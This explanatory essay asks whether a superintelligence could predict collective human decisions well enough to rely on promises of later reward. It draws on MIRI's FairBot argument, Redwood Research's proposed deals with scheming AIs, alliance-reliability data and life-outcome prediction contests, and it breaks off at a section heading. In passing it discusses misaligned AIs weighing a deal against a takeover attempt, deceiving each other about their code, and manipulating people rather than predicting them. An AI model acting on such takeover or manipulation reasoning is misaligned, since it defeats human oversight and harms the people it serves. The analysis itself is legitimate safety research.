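# Can a superintelligence predict what human societies will decide?

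## The question, and how accurate a forecast must be to rely on it

A collective decision is an outcome that many people's choices produce together, such as a referendum result, or a choice made in a group's name, such as a cabinet's vote to leave a treaty. Election results, laws, wars and uprisings all count. Pollsters, intelligence services and political scientists have long tried to forecast such decisions. The question here is how much better a superintelligence could do, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would still have to obey physics and work from what it can observe.

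The answer matters most for promises. If a government, or humanity as a whole, offers an AI system a later reward for good behaviour now, the offer is worth something to the system only if it can foresee that people will deliver the reward. In this case, the AI system is the modeler, the party that makes the forecast, and it has to forecast what a society will do.

### The argument about trust

The question comes from a claim about which minds can trust each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. He argues that humans cannot take part in whatever schemes superintelligences use to coordinate, because humans cannot reason reliably about superintelligences' code. In a world with twenty superintelligences and humanity, he expects an equilibrium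 in which "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, explain the reasoning at length in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two suspects each choose whether to inform on the other. Each serves two years if both stay silent and three if both inform. If only one informs, that one serves one year and the other serves four. Each suspect serves one year less by informing, whatever the other does, so two suspects who reason this way both inform and serve three years each instead of two.

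MIRI's researchers looked for a way to achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by letting the players be programs that can read each other's source code. Their program FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. Anyone designing a program to play against FairBot has a practical reason to make it trustworthy, because FairBot can detect a betrayal before it happens.

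On this account, humans cannot play FairBot's part because they cannot tell whether an AI will keep its word. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to someone buying a used car from cleverer salesmen who can tell which customers are gullible. AIs would have better options among themselves. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might "mutually inspect each other's minds" or jointly build a third AI that both trust. Humans could not check the third AI's design.

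FairBot is a toy model of how AIs might trust each other, and Yudkowsky and Soares present it as one. They use proof to stand in for more general kinds of reasoning and do not expect real AIs to run on proofs. The practical record so far is poor. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes the one open tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code. Attempts at analysis failed so badly that the top three finishers ignored the opponent's code and played at random. Marcellino, in *Joey Marcellino's Shortform*, points out that a superintelligence's source code is likely to be a neural network, about which it may be computationally infeasible to prove anything. A reader replied that this might stop being true deep into an intelligence explosion. Peter McCluskey raises a simpler worry in *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), that an AI might deceive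 the others about which code it is running.

Other writers doubt that humans would be left out. Thompson (2025) applies the economics of predatory rulers to a superintelligence that wants to acquire as much as it can, and finds that, under fairly weak conditions, it would not take everything. If people can flee to a rival AI, competition restrains it. If it rules alone, its stake in what people produce restrains it. If it has no long-term stake, people can still withhold future output, which gives it a reason to trade on credit instead of stealing. Humans fare worse in each successive case. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who thinks that a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, might prefer making a deal with humans to attempting a takeover.

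Most of this dispute is about whether humans could trust an AI. In a trade that stretches over time, the AI also needs to trust the humans, and several of the arguments assume that the stronger party can predict how the weaker one will behave. The salesmen in the used-car story know who is gullible. Glass imagines a first meeting between two civilisations in deep space and supposes that the more advanced one can form "a remarkably accurate picture of the recipient's strategy". This may be a fair assumption about one buyer on one afternoon, but it is a much larger one about a country over thirty years.

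### What a society's promise depends on

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when other actors believe that whoever made it will follow through. Others can come to believe this about a program by reading its code, but a society has no code to read. According to Glass, anything people know about an organisation's strategy comes from investigating it through observation, analysis and summary. So an AI system would have to forecast whether a society will keep a commitment, as a human analyst does, though presumably much better.

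Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes deals with AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals but are still too weak to take over. An AI company would donate money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests, and in return the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research or report security holes. Most of the money would sit in escrow until civilisation has stabilised and people have better tools for judging whether the AI kept its side. By then the company may have new owners, courts may have ruled on whether the foundation is legal, and the foundation may have lost its money to taxes or war. An AI weighing the deal would have to forecast these events, over which the people who signed it have very little control.

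Adding more signatories to a deal helps less than one might hope. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* observes that "all of future humanity" cannot be a party because it does not exist yet, and that people alive today have no authority to commit the resources of the far future. Elections add to the problem. Rubin, in *High, Dry and Allied*, describes a large literature on how electoral and other domestic institutions affect how much states trust each other's security commitments. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes that people routinely lie to AI systems when testing them, so an AI system, unlike a foreign government, may also wonder whether the offer is real.

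All of this gets harder as a forecast's horizon, the time between making the forecast and the event, gets longer. Suppose a promise has to survive ten elections over 20 years, and each new government leaves it alone with probability 95%, given that all the earlier ones did. The promise then survives all ten with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. To raise that to 90%, each government would have to leave it alone with probability of about 99%. These numbers are invented, but any promise that later majorities can revoke has to survive each of them in the same way. This is one reason the *Taxonomy* recommends deals that both sides can complete and check in the near term.

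### Good odds and named outcomes

Accuracy can be measured in several ways, and a modeler can do well on one measure but be useless on another. Suppose governments make 300 promises and keep 210. The base rate, or how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases, is 70%.

A modeler who knows only the base rate gives each of the 300 promises a 70% chance of being kept. This modeler is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match frequencies: of the events given 70%, 70% happen. But it cannot tell which 90 promises governments will break. A better-informed modeler is also perfectly calibrated. It gives 95% to 200 of the promises, of which governments keep 190, and 20% to the other 100, of which they keep 20.

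The Brier score reflects the difference. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the government keeps the promise and 0.49 if it does not. Over all 300 promises, the first modeler averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and the better-informed one averages 0.085. Answering 50% to everything would give 0.25. Skill is the proportional improvement over a simple rule such as the base rate, so the better-informed modeler's skill is 1 − 0.085/0.21, or about 0.60.

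For quantities such as turnout or vote share, researchers often report holdout R², the share of the variation in new cases that a model accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Suppose that in districts the model has never seen, guessing the average turnout gives a mean squared error of 100 and the model gives 80. The model's holdout R² is then 0.20. For yes-or-no outcomes, R² equals Brier skill when the simple rule is to forecast the base rate of those same new cases.

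None of these measures requires the modeler to say flatly "kept" or "broken". If it has to, the modeler with only the base rate should say "kept" every time, and it will be right in 70% of cases without knowing anything about them individually. The better-informed modeler will be right in 90%, with 30 errors. Those errors are irreducible if no reasoning could remove them without new information. In that case, honest odds are the best anyone can offer, and requiring a definite answer only hides the uncertainty.

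How finely the question divides the possibilities also matters. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and the power to make the big decisions, and require the human residents to obey. They predict that the humans will end up with nearly all the power, and point out that this prediction doesn't require knowing the day of the revolution or the new form of government. Whether a promise will be kept can be harder to predict. "Will the payment arrive in 2047?" sounds like a coarse question, but the answer may depend on one close election.

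### The threshold for relying on a promise

How good do the odds have to be? Let G be what the modeler gains if it relies on a promise and people keep it, and L what it loses if it relies on the promise and they break it, both compared with not relying on it at all. Let p be the probability that they keep it. Relying is then worth, on average,

pG − (1 − p)L.

This is positive when p(G + L) is greater than L, so relying pays when

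p > L/(G + L).

The threshold is 0.5 if the gain and the loss are equal, and 0.9 if the loss from a broken promise is nine times the gain from a kept one. In the used-car story, a working car is worth 10,000 dollars to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is 8,000. The gain G is therefore 2,000 and the loss L is 8,000, so the buyer should pay only if the chance that the car works is above 0.8.

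The table applies the rule to the 300 promises and adds a modeler with slightly better information than the base rate. This modeler is also perfectly calibrated, and it gives half of the promises a probability of 80% and the other half 60%. Each modeler relies on exactly the promises to which it gives a probability above the threshold.

| Forecasts | Brier score | Total gain if L = G | Total gain if L = 9G |
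|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for all 300 | 0.21 | 120G | 0 (relies on none) |
| 80% for 150, 60% for 150 | 0.20 | 120G | 0 (relies on none) |
| 95% for 200, 20% for 100 | 0.085 | 180G | 100G |

If relying on a broken promise loses as much as relying on a kept one gains, a modeler that knows only the base rate gains two thirds of what it would with the best forecasts. It could reasonably skip the hard work of studying the particular society. If the loss is nine times the gain, the same modeler would rely on no promises and gain nothing, even though governments would have kept 190 of the 200 safest.

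The forecasts in the middle row have skill, but they don't improve the modeler's results at either set of stakes. Both 80% and 60% are above the 0.5 threshold and below the 0.9 threshold, so the modeler makes the same choices it would have made without the forecasts. They would help only if the threshold were between 0.6 and 0.8. A forecast is useful only if it could change the choice, so a higher R² or a lower Brier score does not by itself show that a society's promises have become more useful to anyone.

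Redwood Research notes that people can make up for weak credibility by offering a higher payoff, and a higher payoff lowers the threshold for p, the probability that they keep the promise. Suppose an AI system sees a 1% chance of seizing everything, must give up the attempt to accept a deal, and values resources in proportion to their amount. If people offer it 1.1% of everything, it gains 0.1 percentage points if they keep the promise and loses 1 if they don't, so it needs p above 0.91. If they offer 10%, it stands to gain 9 points against the same loss, so it needs p above only 0.1. The system therefore needs to be nearly certain about human behaviour when people offer it only slightly more than its chance of winning by force.

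Two things limit this remedy. The threshold climbs as the system gets stronger: with a 50% chance of seizing everything, even an offer of 60% requires p above 0.83. And Redwood Research warns that implausibly high offers might themselves reduce credibility, in which case a bigger G brings a smaller p with it. (A powerful enough system might also raise p by acting on people instead of predicting them, which is a separate ability.)

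### How often states honour their alliances

Base rates for collective promises are scarce. The best-studied case is probably the military alliance, in which a state promises to do something costly, often years later and under a different government. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) found that states fulfil their alliance commitments in war about 75% of the time, the same figure Leeds and colleagues reported in 2000. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann 2018) updated the data, extended them to cover 1816 to 2003, and found a rate of 50%.

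The gap comes largely from the years covered. The older data set ended in 1944, and Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found that reliability differed sharply before and after the Second World War. If states kept roughly three quarters of their commitments in the earlier wars and half over the whole period, they must have kept fewer than half in the later ones. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, also reports that recent studies find low rates.

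For a modeler with equal stakes, whether to rely on an ally depends on which estimate is used. Relying on the ally is clearly worthwhile at 75%, but worth nothing on average at 50%. Both estimates are below the used-car buyer's threshold of 80%, and further below 90%.

The rate at which states keep their promises also depends on which promises are counted. The political scientists Nieman and Gibler point out that alliances in peaceful surroundings are seldom tested, so allies seldom break them. They argue that this makes democracies look like better allies than they are. Suppose wars call on 20 of 100 alliances, and allies honour 10 of those 20. States then honoured half of the commitments that were tested, but 90% of all the alliances were never broken. The first figure is the relevant one for an AI system with money in escrow, because a promise to pay is always tested on the payment date.

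Alliances may also overstate how reliably humans would keep a promise to an AI system, because they mostly join states that expect to need each other again. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the treaties that European colonists made with Native American peoples and broke once those peoples could no longer resist. They use the case to warn about what a superintelligence might do to humans, but it applies equally to what humans might do to an AI system that has already carried out its side of a bargain. They also mention rulers who rewarded foreign supporters generously, so the record is mixed, and nobody seems to have counted how often such promises were kept. According to Redwood Research, people are only now starting to build a track record of deals with AI systems. A modeler with a lot at stake would therefore need to study the particular people and institutions that made the promise, not just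 base rates.

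## Error that better reasoning cannot remove: predicting individual lives

To study the people behind a promise, a modeler has to forecast what particular people will do. Social scientists have measured how well this works, but mostly for outcomes like school grades, evictions and job losses, because surveys have followed thousands of ordinary families for years and nobody has comparable data on cabinet ministers. The forecasts were poor. A superintelligence could do much better with the same data if the forecasters reasoned badly, but not if the data lack the information needed to predict the outcomes.

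### Two parts of the error

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate these two explanations with a standard result from statistics. Let X be everything the modeler has on record about a person, Y the outcome, and f(X) the forecast, which the modeler has learned from other people's records and outcomes. People are "observationally identical" if their records agree on every item. The modeler has to give all of them the same forecast, and the one with the smallest expected squared error is their average outcome, written E(Y | X). The expected squared error of any forecast is then

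E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²].

The error in a forecast for one person is the difference between the person's outcome and their group's average, plus the difference between that average and the forecast. When the square of this sum is averaged over the group, the cross term drops out because people's differences from their own group's average add up to zero.

E[Var(Y | X)] is the irreducible error, the amount by which outcomes vary among people with identical records. It does not contain f, so changing the forecasting method does not affect it. E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²] is the learning error, which arises when the forecast for a record differs from the average outcome among people with that record.

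Suppose four 15-year-olds have identical records, and their average school grades, on a scale from 1 to 4, are 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0. The group average is 3.0. The squared distances from it are 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 1, which average 0.625, and this is the irreducible error. A modeler that forecasts 2.6 for each child adds a learning error of 0.4², or 0.16, for a total of 0.785. Better reasoning could move the forecast to 3.0 and remove the 0.16, but it could not reduce the 0.625 as long as the four records are identical.

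Suppose the survey researchers had also asked whether an adult outside the household helps the child get to school. The children with grades of 2.0 and 2.5 answer no, and the other two answer yes. The modeler can now forecast 2.25 for the first pair and 3.75 for the second, and the irreducible error falls to 0.0625, a tenth of what it was. The children are the same, so the size of the irreducible error depends on what information the modeler has about them. A neighbour who knows more about a child may be able to predict grades that a survey researcher cannot.

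The same arithmetic applies to the 300 promises. The modeler that knew only the base rate could not tell the promises apart, so its score of 0.21 was their variance, 0.7 × 0.3. All of its error was therefore irreducible. The better-informed modeler also had no learning error, and its irreducible error was smaller.

Perfect reasoning would reduce the learning error to zero but leave the irreducible error. The highest R² that anyone can reach with a given set of records is therefore 1 minus the irreducible error divided by the total variance. This maximum is hard to determine. Even 12,942 yes-or-no items per person would allow 2^12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. No two people would share a record, so researchers could not measure how much outcomes differ among people with identical records. They have to infer the maximum from how well the best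 forecasts do.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known attempt to predict individual lives, a contest. It used data from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study (since renamed the Future of Families study), which has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. The study deliberately includes many children of unmarried parents. Researchers collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They questioned mothers, fathers, other caregivers and teachers, and from age 9 the children themselves. They also visited homes to test vocabulary and reading, take measurements such as height and weight, and observe the home and neighbourhood.

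By 2017 the researchers had collected the age-15 data but not yet released them, which made a fair contest possible. The organisers gave participants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9, along with six age-15 outcomes for half of the families. Participants had to predict the same outcomes for the other half, and the organisers scored them on families whose outcomes no participant had seen. Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning methods built purely for predictive accuracy.

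The best holdout R² was 0.23 for material hardship, a measure of problems such as hunger and unpaid bills, and 0.19 for school grades. The best scores were 0.05 or 0.06 for the child's grit (perseverance), eviction and the caregiver's participation in job training, and 0.03 for whether the caregiver had been laid off.

With an R² of 0.19, the typical error (the root of the mean squared error) is still √0.81, or 90%, of what it would be from guessing the average grade for every child. The eviction score is about as good as that of the modeler who gave half of the 300 promises a probability of 80% and the other half 60%. That modeler's forecasts changed none of its choices at either set of stakes.

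The organisers also built a simple benchmark, a regression on four variables chosen by an expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age 9. It did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others, so even the best of the 160 teams gained little accuracy from the thousands of other variables.

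Salganik and colleagues then compared the entries with each other and found that the predictions were much alike, although the teams had used a variety of methods. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, and combining entries barely helped. The error depended strongly on which family the teams were predicting and only weakly on the technique. All the teams did well on many of the children and badly on the same few, who tended to have unusually high or low grades. For eviction, layoff and job training, the errors were large in families where the event happened and small where it didn't.

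Some of this error might be removed with more data. When 160 teams miss the same children, the trouble is presumably in the data and not in the teams. The files may lack the facts that set those children apart, or they may contain the facts but too few examples for anyone to learn what the facts mean. All the teams learned from the same 2,121 families, so a shortage of examples would have affected all of them. Lundberg and colleagues show that the shortage is severe: even if an expert could narrow the variables down to 1,000 and allow only simple effects and interactions between pairs, there would still be 500,500 coefficients to estimate.

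The contest sets only an upper limit on the irreducible error. One entry predicted grades from these files with an R² of 0.19, so the irreducible error is at most about 81% of the variance, allowing for chance in the sample. It could be 80% or 30%, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

### Hundreds of outcomes instead of six

The contest's six outcomes might also have been unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used data on the same families up to age 9 to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, ranging from household income to how often the child eats breakfast. For each outcome, the researchers trained up to 15,160 models, combining different ways of scaling the data, selecting variables and modeling. They chose the best procedure on one part of the data and scored it on another, so that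 chance success in the selection would not inflate the score. On the five outcomes also included in the contest, their results were close to those of the winners.

The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen procedure did no better than guessing the average. A model with an R² of 0.03 can still be useful. Suppose an event happens to 10% of families, and a model correctly divides them into one half with a 5% risk and another with a 15% risk. Its R² is about 0.03, though the second half faces three times the risk of the first. The model could help an agency decide where to send social workers, but it would be little use for predicting what will happen to one family.

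Cantrell and colleagues also compared each winning procedure with a regression on the single variable most closely associated with the outcome. They measured skill as the gain in R² over that regression, and the median gain was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was 0.06. The table lists some of the best-predicted outcomes.

| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the winning procedure | R² with one variable |
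|---|---|---|
| Caregiver is married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Doctor has diagnosed the child with asthma | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Household received food stamps in the past year | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The complex models predicted height better than a model that used only the child's sex. That advantage disappeared when the researchers added the child's height relative to other children at age 9, and the two-variable model also reached 0.62. Most of these outcomes continue something already visible when the child was 9, such as a marriage, a body type or an income. A modeler can forecast them fairly well by assuming that nothing will change, and a more sophisticated model adds little.

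Two other patterns were weaker. Outcomes that concerned only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those that concerned only the child. Composite scales, which combine the answers to several questions, had a median of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. The researchers had expected this second pattern, because adding up several answers partly cancels the accidents that affect each one. For example, it is easier to predict a teenager's average grade than her grade in mathematics.

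Some of the failure in these studies comes from learning with too few examples, and a modeler that needed fewer would have done better. The best possible rule for a given set of records can never have a true R² below 0, because the modeler can always guess the average. So when a trained model does worse than the average, and chance in the test sample doesn't explain it, the shortfall must be learning error. The one-variable regression also beat the winning procedure for 31% of outcomes, even though that regression was among the candidates. Cantrell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of picking the best candidate with limited data.

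### What the survey missed

To find out where the rest of the error came from, Lundberg and colleagues held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades the contest's best algorithm had badly over- or underestimated, and some whose grades it had predicted about right. The person leading each interview knew neither the grades nor the forecast.

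Some of what they heard concerned events after age 9, when the data used for the forecasts ended. A boy they call Charles attended an online school and usually worked in the family dining room, where his parents could see him. During the one term for which the survey recorded his grades, he worked in the basement and often played video games. The algorithm had forecast a grade average of 3.15, and he reported 1.75. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered. Because the errors are squared, this error of 1.4 points counts as much as 49 errors of 0.2 points.

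No questionnaire given when Charles was nine could have recorded the basement. Someone following the family from month to month could have noticed it, and would then have made a better forecast of that term's grades. Much of the error that was irreducible six years ahead could have been avoided in a forecast made six weeks ahead.

Other facts existed by age 9, but the survey had no question about them. A girl called Lola, who did much better than forecast, had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school each morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. The survey recorded still other facts too coarsely. Hennessey, who did much worse than forecast, had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four possible answers. Children whose homes were probably far calmer than hers gave the same answer.

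The interviewers found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts. A neighbour mattered in one family, and a landlord who built a home gym in the basement mattered in another. But people were explaining outcomes they already knew, and a plausible story doesn't prove what caused an outcome. Interviews with forty families can show what kinds of facts the questionnaires missed, but not how much of the unexplained 81% each kind accounts for.

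Part of that 81% may come from misreported grades. The contest's outcomes were self-reported, so if a child misremembers or overstates their grades, even a perfect forecast of the real grades would count as wrong.

### Are lives inherently unpredictable?

The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) argues from the contest that many unobserved random shocks occur in the long gap between the data and the outcomes, and that they substantially lower the "theoretical ceiling of predictability". Salganik and colleagues were more cautious and wrote of practical limits in some settings.

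Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out the assumptions needed to conclude from the contest's scores that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The scores must hold for similar families, which they accept because the contest kept the test outcomes secret. Low scores must also be the norm for other outcomes and in other data. This is mostly true, since forecasts of reoffending, death and long-term unemployment are weak too. But they cite one study of people in their forties that reached an R² of 0.53 for hourly wages, and another that predicted with high accuracy which students would drop out. The families must also be typical, but these were poorer and more marginalised than average, and their children were at a notoriously volatile age.

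The last assumption is the hardest to defend. It requires that the best entries come close to the best possible rule and that the files contain everything relevant. Freiesleben and Zezulka doubt the first because a few thousand families is a very small sample for 12,942 variables, and the interviews are evidence against the second. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore reject the strong conclusion and keep a narrower one: many individual outcomes can be predicted better than chance, but forecasts from the data typically available will very likely be poor, especially for young and marginalised people.

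The narrower conclusion is the one that bears on promises to AI systems, though it applies to them imperfectly. A collective decision sometimes depends on one person, such as a judge with the deciding vote on whether a foundation may pay an AI system what a company promised it. Judges are settled adults with long public records, so they may well be easier to predict than 15-year-olds. But the outcomes that Cantrell and colleagues predicted best were mostly ones with an earlier recorded value, and no judge has a history of rulings on promises to AI systems. Decisions that pool the choices of very many people are different. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) points out that an R² that is unpersuasive for forecasting individuals can still be valuable for estimates about a population.

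In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) object to inferring a limit on prediction from today's scores. They write that claims that an error is irreducible are "entirely conditional on information sets". They use "irreducible" more strictly than Lundberg and colleagues do. They count missing questions and coarse answers as ignorance that researchers could in principle remove, and reserve "irreducible" for the randomness that would remain with perfect records and a perfect prediction rule. Nobody can measure that randomness, because nobody can tell when all the ignorance is gone. They suggest that life trajectories might one day be trivial to predict.

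The argument that nobody can know the ceiling on prediction is low also implies that nobody can know it is high, and Yan and Rahal allow that the random part of an outcome may be large. Researchers can sometimes estimate the size of that part, when they understand the source of the randomness well enough. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026), a paper on a Dutch forecasting contest, did this by simulating the element of chance in conception and pregnancy. No one has a comparable model of chance for grades or cabinet votes.

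Learning error is easier to demonstrate, because a better method can reduce it without any new facts about the people concerned. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 members of a German household survey, written out as text. Given a history up to some point, the model predicted the next event and the person's age when it would happen. It predicted the right type of event in 61.6% of cases, against 58.2% for the best conventional method, and both the right type and the right age in 35.3%, against 15.0%. The older methods had evidently left a lot of information about timing unused. The gain in predicting the type of event was small, and the model was still wrong in 38% of cases. Some of its correct predictions were also easy, such as the end of military service after its start.

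Liu and colleagues credit general knowledge that the language model had picked up before it saw the survey, such as how apprenticeships relate to certificates. Such knowledge can substitute for examples. Lundberg and colleagues had considered whether an expert could pick out the few variables that matter from thousands, and saw no evidence that anyone yet knows enough about the life course to do so. A superintelligence might acquire that knowledge. It would then predict more accurately from the same data than the 160 teams did, up to a limit that nobody has measured.

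Differences in how far ahead forecasts extend complicate any comparison with promises. Yan and Rahal note that it is easier to predict someone's vote at the next election than three elections from now. The contest's horizon was six years. Cantrell and colleagues say that the models used by American social services often predict outcomes only weeks or months ahead, and they expect accuracy to fall as the horizon grows. Shorter forecasts might therefore be more accurate than these studies suggest, while forecasts about a promise that runs for 20 or 30 years would probably be less accurate.

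The contest was also easier than real forecasting in one respect, because the teams could study the age-15 outcomes of half the families before predicting those of the other half. Someone forecasting when the children were nine would have had to learn from an earlier generation and hope that the same patterns still held. A modeler asked today about a payment due in 2047 has the same problem, because it has no outcomes from 2047 to learn from.

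Giving the same questionnaire to more people would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. Asking the same people more questions would reduce the irreducible error, but could increase the learning error, because a model would have more to learn from the same number of examples.

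## How far more data could close the gap

"More data" can mean more cases, more facts about each case, or fresher facts. More cases reduce the learning error. More facts reduce the irreducible error, and so do fresher facts, because less can happen between the last observation and the outcome. If a modeler is predicting whether a parliament will honour a promise, more cases would be the records of other parliaments, more facts would be the members' private letters, and fresher facts would be this week's count of likely votes instead of last year's.

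Cantrell and colleagues had over 15,000 variables but too few families to use most of them, so each model kept at most 50. They also dropped variables that recorded very rare conditions, because chance correlations with these made the forecasts worse. A contest in the Netherlands offered many variables and, in one of its two parts, millions of cases.

### The Dutch births contest

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes PreFer (Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands). Participants received data up to the end of 2020 on Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 and had to predict who would have or adopt a child between 2021 and 2023.

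The first part of the contest used a panel of Dutch households that regularly answer questionnaires about health, work, values, relationships and other topics. Participants could use more than 30,000 variables, but the organisers knew the outcome for only 1,382 people. They released 987 of these outcomes for training and kept 395 for scoring. 147 researchers in 41 teams submitted 69 working models. The second part used government registers covering the whole target population, about 6 million people. They record income, jobs, education, addresses and partnerships, in some cases since the mid-1990s, and link people to their relatives, neighbours, colleagues and former classmates. Twelve teams used the registers and could train their models on about 4 million people.

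The organisers scored the models by F1, which suits uncommon outcomes better than the percentage of right answers. (A model that predicted no births at all would be right about 85% of the register population.) F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the people picked out by the model who did have a child. Recall is the share of the people who had a child whom the model picked out. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

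F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An F1 score is 1 for a perfect model and low if either precision or recall is low. The best register model had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.64, so its F1 was 0.59. The best survey model had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.66, so its F1 was 0.76. Both did well by the standards of the Fragile Families Challenge. The register model had a holdout R² of 0.35 and the survey model 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the most predictable outcome in that contest. But 45% of the people the register model picked out did not have a child.

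The two F1 scores are not directly comparable, because 22% of the survey sample had a child but only 15% of the register population did, and a high F1 is easier to reach when the outcome is more common. A model that answered "yes" for everybody would score 0.36 on the survey and 0.26 on the registers. The survey's 22% was too high because the organisers kept people who reported a birth before leaving the panel, but had to exclude those who left without reporting one, since their outcome was unknown.

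Sivak and colleagues corrected for this in two steps. First, they looked up missing outcomes in the registers, which enlarged the survey's training sample to 1,688 people and lowered its birth rate to 15%. The survey model's F1 fell to 0.68. They then lowered the test sample's birth rate to 15% too, by randomly removing people who had had a child, and F1 fell to 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.69), which is no longer clearly better than 0.59. But when both models made forecasts for the same survey respondents, the survey model had the smaller mean squared error, 0.09 against 0.12. The test may have favoured the survey model, since it was trained on members of the same panel. Even so, the registers' 4 million cases did not make up for the information that only the survey contained.

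Much of that came from people's own plans. The survey asked respondents whether they expected to have more children, and within how many years. Sivak and colleagues combined the two answers into one variable, and a simple regression on that variable alone reached an F1 of 0.64. Only 38% of the 69 models did better. When the researchers retrained the winning model without any questions about intentions, its F1 dropped from 0.76 to 0.65. The same change lowered the F1 of another model, which used every available variable from the last four years of the survey, from 0.71 to 0.54.

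A modeler forecasting a vote could presumably also learn a lot by asking the voters. But the Dutch respondents had no obvious reason to give misleading answers, whereas a government that wants an AI system to accept an offer has a strong reason to say it will pay.

More elaborate methods did not beat simple ones. The winning register entry used CatBoost, a standard program that combines many decision trees, with its default settings and about 100 variables chosen by hand. One team trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on about 19 million life histories written as sequences of events. Another team turned each person's records into a short biography and fine-tuned an existing language model on the biographies. Both teams scored 0.57. Each biography included a tree-based model's forecast for that person, and the second team attributed most of its score to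 that forecast.

This is weak evidence about what current language models could do, because the team used a small 2024 model (Llama 3.1 8B), limited each biography to about three pages, and had little computing time. The agreement between entries is more informative. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child, and combining entries did not improve on the best single entry.

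### A ceiling estimated from biology

Even a modeler that knew everyone's plans could not predict some births, because conception and pregnancy involve chance. To estimate how much this matters, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population with the ages, partnerships and intentions of 1,231 women from the survey. In the simulation, nothing else that a modeler could know affects who has a child. Every woman who has a partner and wants a child within three years starts trying at once and keeps trying. Each is given a monthly chance of conceiving and an age at which she becomes sterile, both drawn at random from published distributions. Each month, the simulation randomly determines whether she conceives and, if she does, whether the pregnancy ends in a live birth, with odds that depend on age.

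People without a partner never have a child in the simulation. Neither do those who have a partner but don't want a child, unless contraception fails. Nobody knows how many Dutch births result from failed contraception. An estimated 17% of births are unplanned, but some of those couples used no contraception or used it incorrectly. The researchers therefore tried shares from 1% to 17% and assigned these births at random.

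Finally, they trained a simple model on part of the artificial population, using everyone's age, partnership and intention, and tested it on the rest. The model has every relevant fact, so its errors come from the chance built into the simulation. If failed contraception accounts for 1% of births, F1 is 0.94 for a population like the survey's and 0.96 for one like the registers'. If it accounts for 17%, the scores fall to 0.86 and 0.88.

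The best survey model is therefore 0.10 to 0.18 below the ceiling. Better data and methods might close part of this gap, but probably not all of it, because the simulation leaves out other sources of chance. People meet partners, separate, lose jobs, fall ill and change their minds, and including these events would lower the ceiling.

The ceiling may also be higher than the simulation suggests, because some of what it treats as luck is unmeasured biology. Genetic data or records of environmental exposure might show who conceives easily. But Sivak and colleagues expect much of this variation to remain unpredictable in practice, because it depends on events in single cells and cycles that nobody is likely to record. To reach even the current ceiling, the survey model's recall would have to rise from 66% to between 83% and 99% without losing precision. Over all the rounds of the contest, the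 recall of the more precise entries rose from 58% to 66%.

### What more cases and fresher facts added

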